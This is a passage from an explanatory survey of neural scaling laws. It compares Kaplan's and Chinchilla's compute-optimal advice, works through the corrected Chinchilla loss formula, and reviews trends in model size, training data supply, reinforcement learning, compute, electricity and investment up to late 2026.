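A network's shape mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

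Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to add parameters. With ten times as much compute, a model should be about 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the scaling exponents, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. But a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

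Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times more compute, they should each grow about 3.2-fold.

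To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla was better at almost everything, and it was also much cheaper to run.

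Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all models and measured some losses partway through training, before the rate had come down. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan's models were also mostly small, and the best model size doesn't follow an exact power law as compute grows.

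### The irreducible loss

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even a perfect model could not reliably predict the number that follows "her favourite number is".

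Kaplan's power laws have no such floor, whereas Chinchilla's curve levels off as the loss approaches *E*.

The first published values for the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of points in a chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and with such small numbers their fitting program stopped too early. Their values implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and their other two methods supported that. The corrected fit also gives about 20:

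*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

For Chinchilla, *N* is 7 × 10¹⁰ and *N*^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the parameter term is 482.01 ÷ 5,915, or 0.081. The same steps give 0.075 for the data term, so the predicted loss is 1.974.

| Model | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss | Irreducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 | 91% |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 92% |
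| Chinchilla with 10 times the parameters | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 | 94% |
| Chinchilla with 10 times the data | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 | 94% |
| Chinchilla with 10 times both | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 96% |

Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. According to the formula, 1 percent more data would have lowered its loss almost three times as much as 1 percent more parameters, for the same increase in compute. For Chinchilla, the two would have helped about equally.

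Increasing both parameters and training data tenfold takes 100 times the compute and lowers Chinchilla's loss by 4.4 percent. The part of the loss that can be removed falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a 13.9 percent chance. The larger model would give it 15.2 percent, and a perfect one 16.2 percent.

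The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 1.3 percent below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on the exam questions. Some of that gain may have come from other changes, such as a better training algorithm.

The floor is uncertain. The original fit put it at 1.69, and the correction raised it by more than the loss falls with 100 times the compute. With the original values, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 6 percent, from 1.921 to 1.806, and 94 percent of what remains is irreducible. Even the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03. The floor also applies only to one mixture of text, tokenized in one way, and it limits how well a model can predict that text, not how well it can write a program or prove a theorem.

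### The pause in parameter counts

According to Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), the parameter counts of the largest models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021, but only about 5 percent a year from then until spring 2026. A slowdown this large, lasting about five years, counts as a stop in scaling for this one quantity, although newer models may be ending it.

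Some leading models shrank. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, its successor GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. The companies don't publish these numbers, so Erdil inferred the last two from prices and speeds. GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4, and generated text much faster. The estimate for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But models with published weights showed the same change. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4.

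The switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's explains part of this, but developers could make that switch only once. A more lasting reason was the cost of running models for users. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so halving a model's size roughly halves the cost of running it.

The corrected formula can be used to estimate how much extra training a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model of 35 billion parameters. The parameter term rises to 0.104, so the data term has to fall to 0.053, which takes about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training then needs 30 percent more compute than Chinchilla's did, but the model uses 70 billion fewer operations for each token it later handles. After about 2.5 trillion tokens, these savings equal the extra training compute. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words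 a day, or about 125 billion tokens, so a model handling all of that traffic would reach that point in about 20 days.

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, about ten times Chinchilla's ratio.

Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Erdil thinks this probably helped produce both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models then made small size even more valuable, because a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees has to produce them all cheaply and quickly.

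Hardware may also have limited model size. A very large model has to be spread over several groups of closely connected chips. Each token passes through the groups in turn, so using too many makes the model slow. Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* puts the limit for a reasonably fast model at about 1.3 trillion parameters on Nvidia's H100 systems of 2023 and 27 trillion on the GB200 racks of 2025. If that is right, part of the pause came from a constraint that has since become much weaker.

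### Mixture-of-experts models

Counting parameters became harder when developers began using only some of them for each token. A dense network uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, many layers contain a set of separate blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The chips must still store all the parameters, but the compute depends mainly on the active ones.

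Hoffmann and colleagues mention the Switch Transformer, a sparse model that already had 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, when the largest dense models had just over 500 billion. They also cite evidence that the advantage of sparse models shrinks at very large sizes, but that research held the number of training tokens fixed, which may have made sparse models look worse.

Nesov estimates that a sparse model using one in eight of its parameters matches a dense model trained with about three times as much compute, and that one using one in thirty matches a dense model trained with about six times as much. Sparse models therefore save compute but need more data, because the best number of tokens per active parameter also rises, threefold in the first case and sixfold in the second.

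The inactive parameters are still useful. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found that total parameters are a better predictor than active parameters of how many obscure facts a model can recall. But comparing models by total parameters alone would overstate how much computation a sparse model does.

| Model | Total parameters | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (2021) | 1.7 trillion | Published |
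| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 (by mid-2026) | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | Published |
| Grok 5 (not yet released) | 6 trillion or more | Statements by Elon Musk |

Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, was the world's largest open model at the time, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It had 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same number for the newer version. The previous Chinese leaders had 1.6 trillion, and a rival, MiniMax, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

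Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, discloses more about their size than its American competitors do about theirs. In November 2025 Musk put Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and 4, and in April 2026 he said that xAI was training models of 6 and 10 trillion, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December. In the meantime xAI had gone back to smaller models, Grok 4.5 with 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.6 with 2 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026).

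If a 10-trillion-parameter model comes out in early 2027, the largest known model size will have grown by about a third a year since the Switch Transformer. That would be much faster than 5 percent a year, but far slower than the tenfold annual growth from 2019 to 2021.

Size estimates for other closed models vary widely. Li fitted a line relating known model sizes to scores on 1,400 factual questions, then used it to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In a forum post, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it raised small models' negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. About a tenth of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. They see the gap as a sign that the method is unreliable, not as evidence for the lower number.

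### How much human text there is

Chinchilla's results made data a much more pressing constraint. A thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 32 times more text under Chinchilla's advice, compared with about 6 times more under Kaplan's.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024) estimated how long the supply of public human text would last. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or roughly 440 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

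Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted their estimate for quality and reuse. Only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text seemed good enough to train on. But they assumed that training on the good text more than once could have the effect of up to five times as much data. These adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in a little under four years. The full model projected that one training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers who train small models on extra data, as Meta did, would reach the limit about a year earlier.

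Finding more text wouldn't delay the date by much. If use grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock five times larger lasts less than two years longer. Private messages and closed social networks might add at least as much text as the public web, but using them would violate people's privacy. Villalobos and colleagues considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

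The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.838 for a dense model with 20 trillion parameters trained on 400 trillion tokens, only 0.021 above the estimated floor. This suggests that such a model would have little predictable structure left to learn. But the estimate extrapolates to about 80,000 times Chinchilla's compute, and 0.021 is smaller than the standard error of the floor.

The growth of training data since 2024 is hard to check, because the leading closed labs don't publish the size of their training sets. Nesov's estimates for a leading model of 2026 imply a training set of about 170 trillion tokens. That would be about 11 times the size of Llama 3's, so growth would not have slowed. Nesov expects developers to run short of text from 2027.

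### Repeated, synthetic and other data

Repeating text is the simplest way to stretch the supply, but it gives diminishing returns. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Muennighoff and others in which repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for cutting the text by as much as 75 percent. Typical models in 2024 were trained on their data one to four times. Nesov considers up to four or five passes plausible.

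When repetition isn't enough, a developer can also use the spare compute to train a larger model. Suppose the compute budget calls for 15 times as many tokens as exist, which is about the shortfall Nesov projects for 2031. Nesov would repeat the text about four times and make the model about four times larger, which uses the same compute. A shortage of data could therefore raise parameter counts again, though such a model would gain less from its size than one trained on enough fresh text.

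Images and video provide less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that adding them would not prevent a data shortage. Scientific and industrial records are another source. Musk plans to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX has produced in 25 years, which could help the model with engineering even if the data adds little to its general knowledge.

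Models can also write their own training text, known as synthetic data. They can produce enough of it: at the rate reported in 2024, OpenAI's models would generate 36.5 trillion words a year. But a model trained mainly on other models' text can lose the rarer features of human writing, and after several rounds of such training the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces these effects.

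Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, programming and games. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Each attempt is new data, so the supply of data depends on compute and on good problems with reliable checkers, not on how much people have written. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely from games it played against itself.

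Erdil points out that this lets developers use far more compute to produce each training token, by generating many attempts and keeping the best, without enlarging the model or the dataset. By 2025 this method was a major part of training, and xAI used a cluster of about 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4's training and reinforcement learning. It is less clear how far the approach extends to work that no program can check, such as judging a legal argument or writing a good novel.

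Reinforcement learning also makes the number of pre-training tokens a less informative measure of data. The Chinchilla formula uses that number to predict loss on human text after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't predict how much a model gains from a million attempts at programming problems. Models could keep improving from such attempts even if the supply of human text stopped growing.

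### Where the exponents might come from

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams measured their exponents without explaining them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues calculate the exponent for data from two properties of the text.

One is how much the preceding tokens help in predicting the next. More tokens always help, but each additional one helps less. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor, and the part above the floor is proportional to *n*^−*γ*, where *n* is the number of preceding tokens. The researchers measured *γ* as about 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles.

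The other property is the correlation between tokens *n* places apart, which also falls as a power law, *n*^−*c*.

A model can learn from a distant token only if the correlation stands out from chance patterns in the training text. In a text of *P* tokens, those chance patterns have a strength of about 1/√*P*. Setting *n*^−*c* equal to 1/√*P* gives the greatest distance the model can use:

*n* = *P*^(1/(2*c*))

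Substituting this *n* into the first power law shows that the loss above the floor is proportional to *P*^(−*γ*/(2*c*)), so the exponent for data is *γ*/(2*c*).

If *c* were 1, 100 times more text would let the model use tokens 10 times further back. With the *γ* of TinyStories, the loss above the floor would then fall by a little over half.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2 and Llama on both collections, and the measured slopes closely matched the predicted ones. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve, because the prediction had no free parameters. But the networks and datasets were small, and the theory covers only the case where data is the limiting input. It also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever is within its usable distance, which the researchers don't expect of shallow networks.

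According to another theory, knowledge comes in separate pieces, and a model learns the common ones first and increasingly rare ones later. But power laws have also appeared in networks trained on artificial data with no power-law structure, so the statistics of language may not be the only cause.

If the exponent comes mainly from the text, larger computers won't improve it. Developers would have to change the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and others in which carefully selecting training examples gave better-than-power-law improvement.

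### Whether the laws have held at larger scales

The general pattern has held over a very wide range. Kaplan's trends covered more than six orders of magnitude in compute. Chinchilla used almost 200 times the compute of the largest runs in the fixed-budget experiments behind it, and it beat Gopher as Hoffmann's team had predicted. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's advice was robust to changes in the original analysis. Several other groups have found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the data.

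The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large models, Chinchilla and Gopher. They also found that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than it would under a power law, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

A formula can fit existing results almost perfectly and still extrapolate badly. In tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in one set of training runs, but its error in predicting larger models was about three times that of a revised formula. The two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. When both were fitted to a more limited selection of runs, however, Chinchilla's error on those predictions was six times larger than the revised formula's.

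Several formulas may also fit the same runs about equally well, a problem that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines. It cites the Delphi project, which reports accurate predictions at 300 times the scale of the fitted runs, and a study by Czech, Xu and colleagues that found systematic biases in one of Chinchilla's three methods.

Farseer, a rival to the Chinchilla formula with nine fitted numbers instead of five, implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with scale. Nesov objects that the experiments behind Farseer stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Nesov's estimate for a leading model of 2026 is more than 400,000 times that. Such a model is also probably sparse, whereas Hoffmann's team fitted the Chinchilla formula to dense models. A commenter on Nesov's post conceded that the experiments cover a small range, but found that even within it Chinchilla's errors formed a clear pattern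 instead of scattering at random, which suggests that the simpler formula is missing something.

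## Neural networks: scaling compute, power and money

Adding parameters or training data takes more compute. Chips now do more computation per dollar, but most of the extra compute has come from spending more money.

### Where the growth in compute comes from

The compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, or about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. The rate is less certain for the most recent years because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

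If training compute grows 5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, spending on a training run has to grow about 3.4 times a year (5 divided by 1.49). Epoch AI's direct estimate of the growth in training costs is similar, at 3.5 times a year.

The table starts from a run that costs $1 billion and assumes that chips keep improving at the same rate.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Years until a run costs $1 trillion |
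|---|---|---|
| 3.36× | 5× | 5.7 |
| 2× | 3× | 10 |
| 1.7× | 2.5× | 13 |
| None | 1.49× | Never |

At the current rate, the trillion-dollar run would use almost 10,000 times more compute than the billion-dollar one. It would cost about as much as all companies together were spending per year on AI chips and data centres in 2026. If spending stayed at $1 billion, better chips alone would increase compute by 49 percent a year, or about 10 times over the same 5.7 years. Growth would slow severely but would still be faster than the growth in transistor counts under Moore's law.

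Better training methods would make up for part of a slowdown in compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year (range twofold to sixfold). *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slower progress. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used about two million times less compute than GPT-4, and they had no access to companies' unpublished methods, so the leading developers may have done better. But developers also need compute to test new ideas, and a fixed budget would leave them less for that.

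### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending about 70 percent a year. The two rates are consistent if computing power per dollar rises about 49 percent a year, since 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5.

Training runs have therefore grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers managed this by training for longer and using a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute.

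That share can't grow for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

To keep quadrupling at that point, the industry would have to raise spending about 2.7-fold each year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

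Supply was already tight in the spring of 2026, when renting a GPU cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year. High-bandwidth memory and packaging, rather than processor dies, limited production in 2025, so manufacturers have to expand all three together.

### Electricity

AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would take about four years to grow from 1 gigawatt to 30, the total for all AI data centres at the end of 2025. The energy efficiency of AI chips improves about 40 percent a year, too slowly to offset the growth in compute.

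Electricity is a small part of the cost, however. OpenAI's Stargate project is a plan to spend $500 billion on sites with just over 9 gigawatts of capacity, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt used all year costs about $530 million, or 1 percent of that $55 billion. A developer could pay twice the usual price for power with little effect on the total. This supports Epoch AI's view that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because developers can afford generators and other sources that would be too expensive for ordinary customers.

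Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Local opposition may be harder to overcome with money. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections.

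### Construction times

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, the capacity of the largest site will have grown by a factor of only about 2.2 a year from November 2026. The compute used in training runs could then keep growing by a factor of 5 a year only if developers spread runs across several sites or made them last longer.

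A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI has estimated how waiting times grow with the size of the investment.

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
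| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project. Investors want to see what one project earns before paying for the next, so longer projects also delay the next investment decision. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. Extrapolating that growth gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and accounting for the delays moved the date to about 2035.

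OpenAI's budget doesn't show this slowdown yet. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Companies can also shorten waiting times. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while sites of that size usually take one to two years.

### How long a run can last

Developers can also get more compute by running the same chips for longer. The length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but a very long run ends up using outdated chips and methods.

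Suppose a developer has to finish on a fixed date. A run of *T* years has to start *T* years earlier. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold and chips 1.35-fold each year, so starting a year earlier means working about 4 times less efficiently (3 × 1.35 = 4.05). The useful result is then proportional to

*T* ÷ 4.05^*T*

This is greatest when *T* is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months), the same as Epoch AI's estimate. By this formula, an 18-month run achieves only slightly more than a 3-month one.

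Runs should reach this length around May 2027, with an estimated range of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the growth in run length, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, at a higher cost, and they can add new chips partway through a run.

### Who pays

AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. It already used up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Much faster growth would require more borrowing, new investors or far higher revenue.

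Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Tripling every quarter would multiply revenue about 80-fold in a year, which Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable.

Investors became more doubtful that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters described worries about financing and the returns on AI spending in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

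A fall in share prices doesn't stop construction that companies have already paid for, and prices can recover. But continuing the trend in compute requires spending to more than triple every year, so growth would slow sharply even if investors kept spending constant.

### The pre-training disappointments of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, many people thought scaling had already stopped. Unnamed employees at leading companies told reporters that models much larger than GPT-4 were bringing only modest gains. Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that the approach "may be hitting a wall". Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expected diminishing returns from pre-training and a year defined by reasoning models, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought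 the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, according to a commenter on Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025).

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, in February 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that the company barely announced it and soon withdrew it. Some commenters on Ord's essay defended the model. One estimated that it had used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before, so people should have expected a smaller improvement. Another noted that it scored about ten times higher than GPT-4 on a test of programming tasks.

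Ord replied that the loss may well have fallen as the scaling laws predicted without making the model much more useful. A model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes, but few users would benefit.

OpenAI then shifted its effort to the later stages of training, using a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was probably the first in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor.

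In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record, which gives evidence about what had happened to pre-training (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). It covers 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software, which they had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a 40 percent chance, and the later model gave it 47 percent.

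Most of that improvement came in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later one.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had hardly better perplexity than GPT-4. OpenAI's pre-training had therefore nearly stalled for almost three years. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5 from 2026. The larger model did lower the loss, though OpenAI found little use for it.

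The stall most likely happened because OpenAI had trouble training larger models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Brockman described the March 2026 model in similar terms. If this is right, the episode resembles Intel's delay at 10 nanometres, when one leading company's difficulties looked like the limit of a technology.

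The test data behind this record are limited, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Raschka (2026) accepts the curve in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* but would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in 2026 came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

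### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

While pre-training stalled, companies scaled reinforcement learning and inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers. Most of this computation goes into writing out long reasoning before the answer.

Ord's longer paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares inference compute with reinforcement learning compute using charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. For o1, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on a mathematics contest from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement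 learning compute.

The number is approximate. A rise from 33 to 66 percent works out to about 16 points per tenfold increase, which would make the factor closer to 4,000. But in a later chart covering both o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from about 26 to 88 percent, close to Ord's rule.

Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. This fits the rule, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests. That would also fit the rule if OpenAI increased reinforcement learning another tenfold, but the company hasn't published the amount.

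At first, reinforcement learning improved models while using very little compute. The table shows how each further tenfold increase in that compute changes the total, if pre-training stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× |

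A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached 100 percent by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that another one or two tenfold increases would end the cheap gains. By the paper's rough estimate, a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. For a company already at Grok 4's level, that would use five years of the world's electricity.

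A tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance more than the same increase in pre-training compute, but the developer pays for it with every answer. If a model reasons with 30 times as many tokens, each answer costs about 30 times as much. Extra pre-training is a single expense that a company can spread over all its users.

Commenters on Ord's essay objected that the published charts come almost entirely from one company and that xAI's chart has no numbers on it. They also said that comparisons between finished models mix the effects of reinforcement learning with those of other changes. Finally, they argued that a company can train its next model on the current model's best reasoning, so spending on inference now can lower costs later.

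Another objection was that companies have strong incentives to invent more efficient methods. A different commenter replied that nobody can forecast such inventions, so they give no reason to expect the old rate of progress to continue. That seems fair, but the same uncertainty equally weakens a forecast that the gains will end. Ord's estimate is reasonable evidence about how OpenAI's methods scaled in 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence about later methods. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, June 2026) reports long, "log-linear" improvement from reinforcement learning, in which each equal gain required multiplying the compute, as in OpenAI's charts.

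### Progress since the first reasoning models

Models have been improving faster, which suggests that scaling has not become less effective overall. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

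| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

These scores, from Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, rise 14 points in about a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons also began to grow about 40 percent faster in 2024.

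Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the change. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4o only 127. At 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

The faster rate may come from a change that each company could make only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement rose once and then held steady, which could mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, the index gives no reason to expect the rate to double again.

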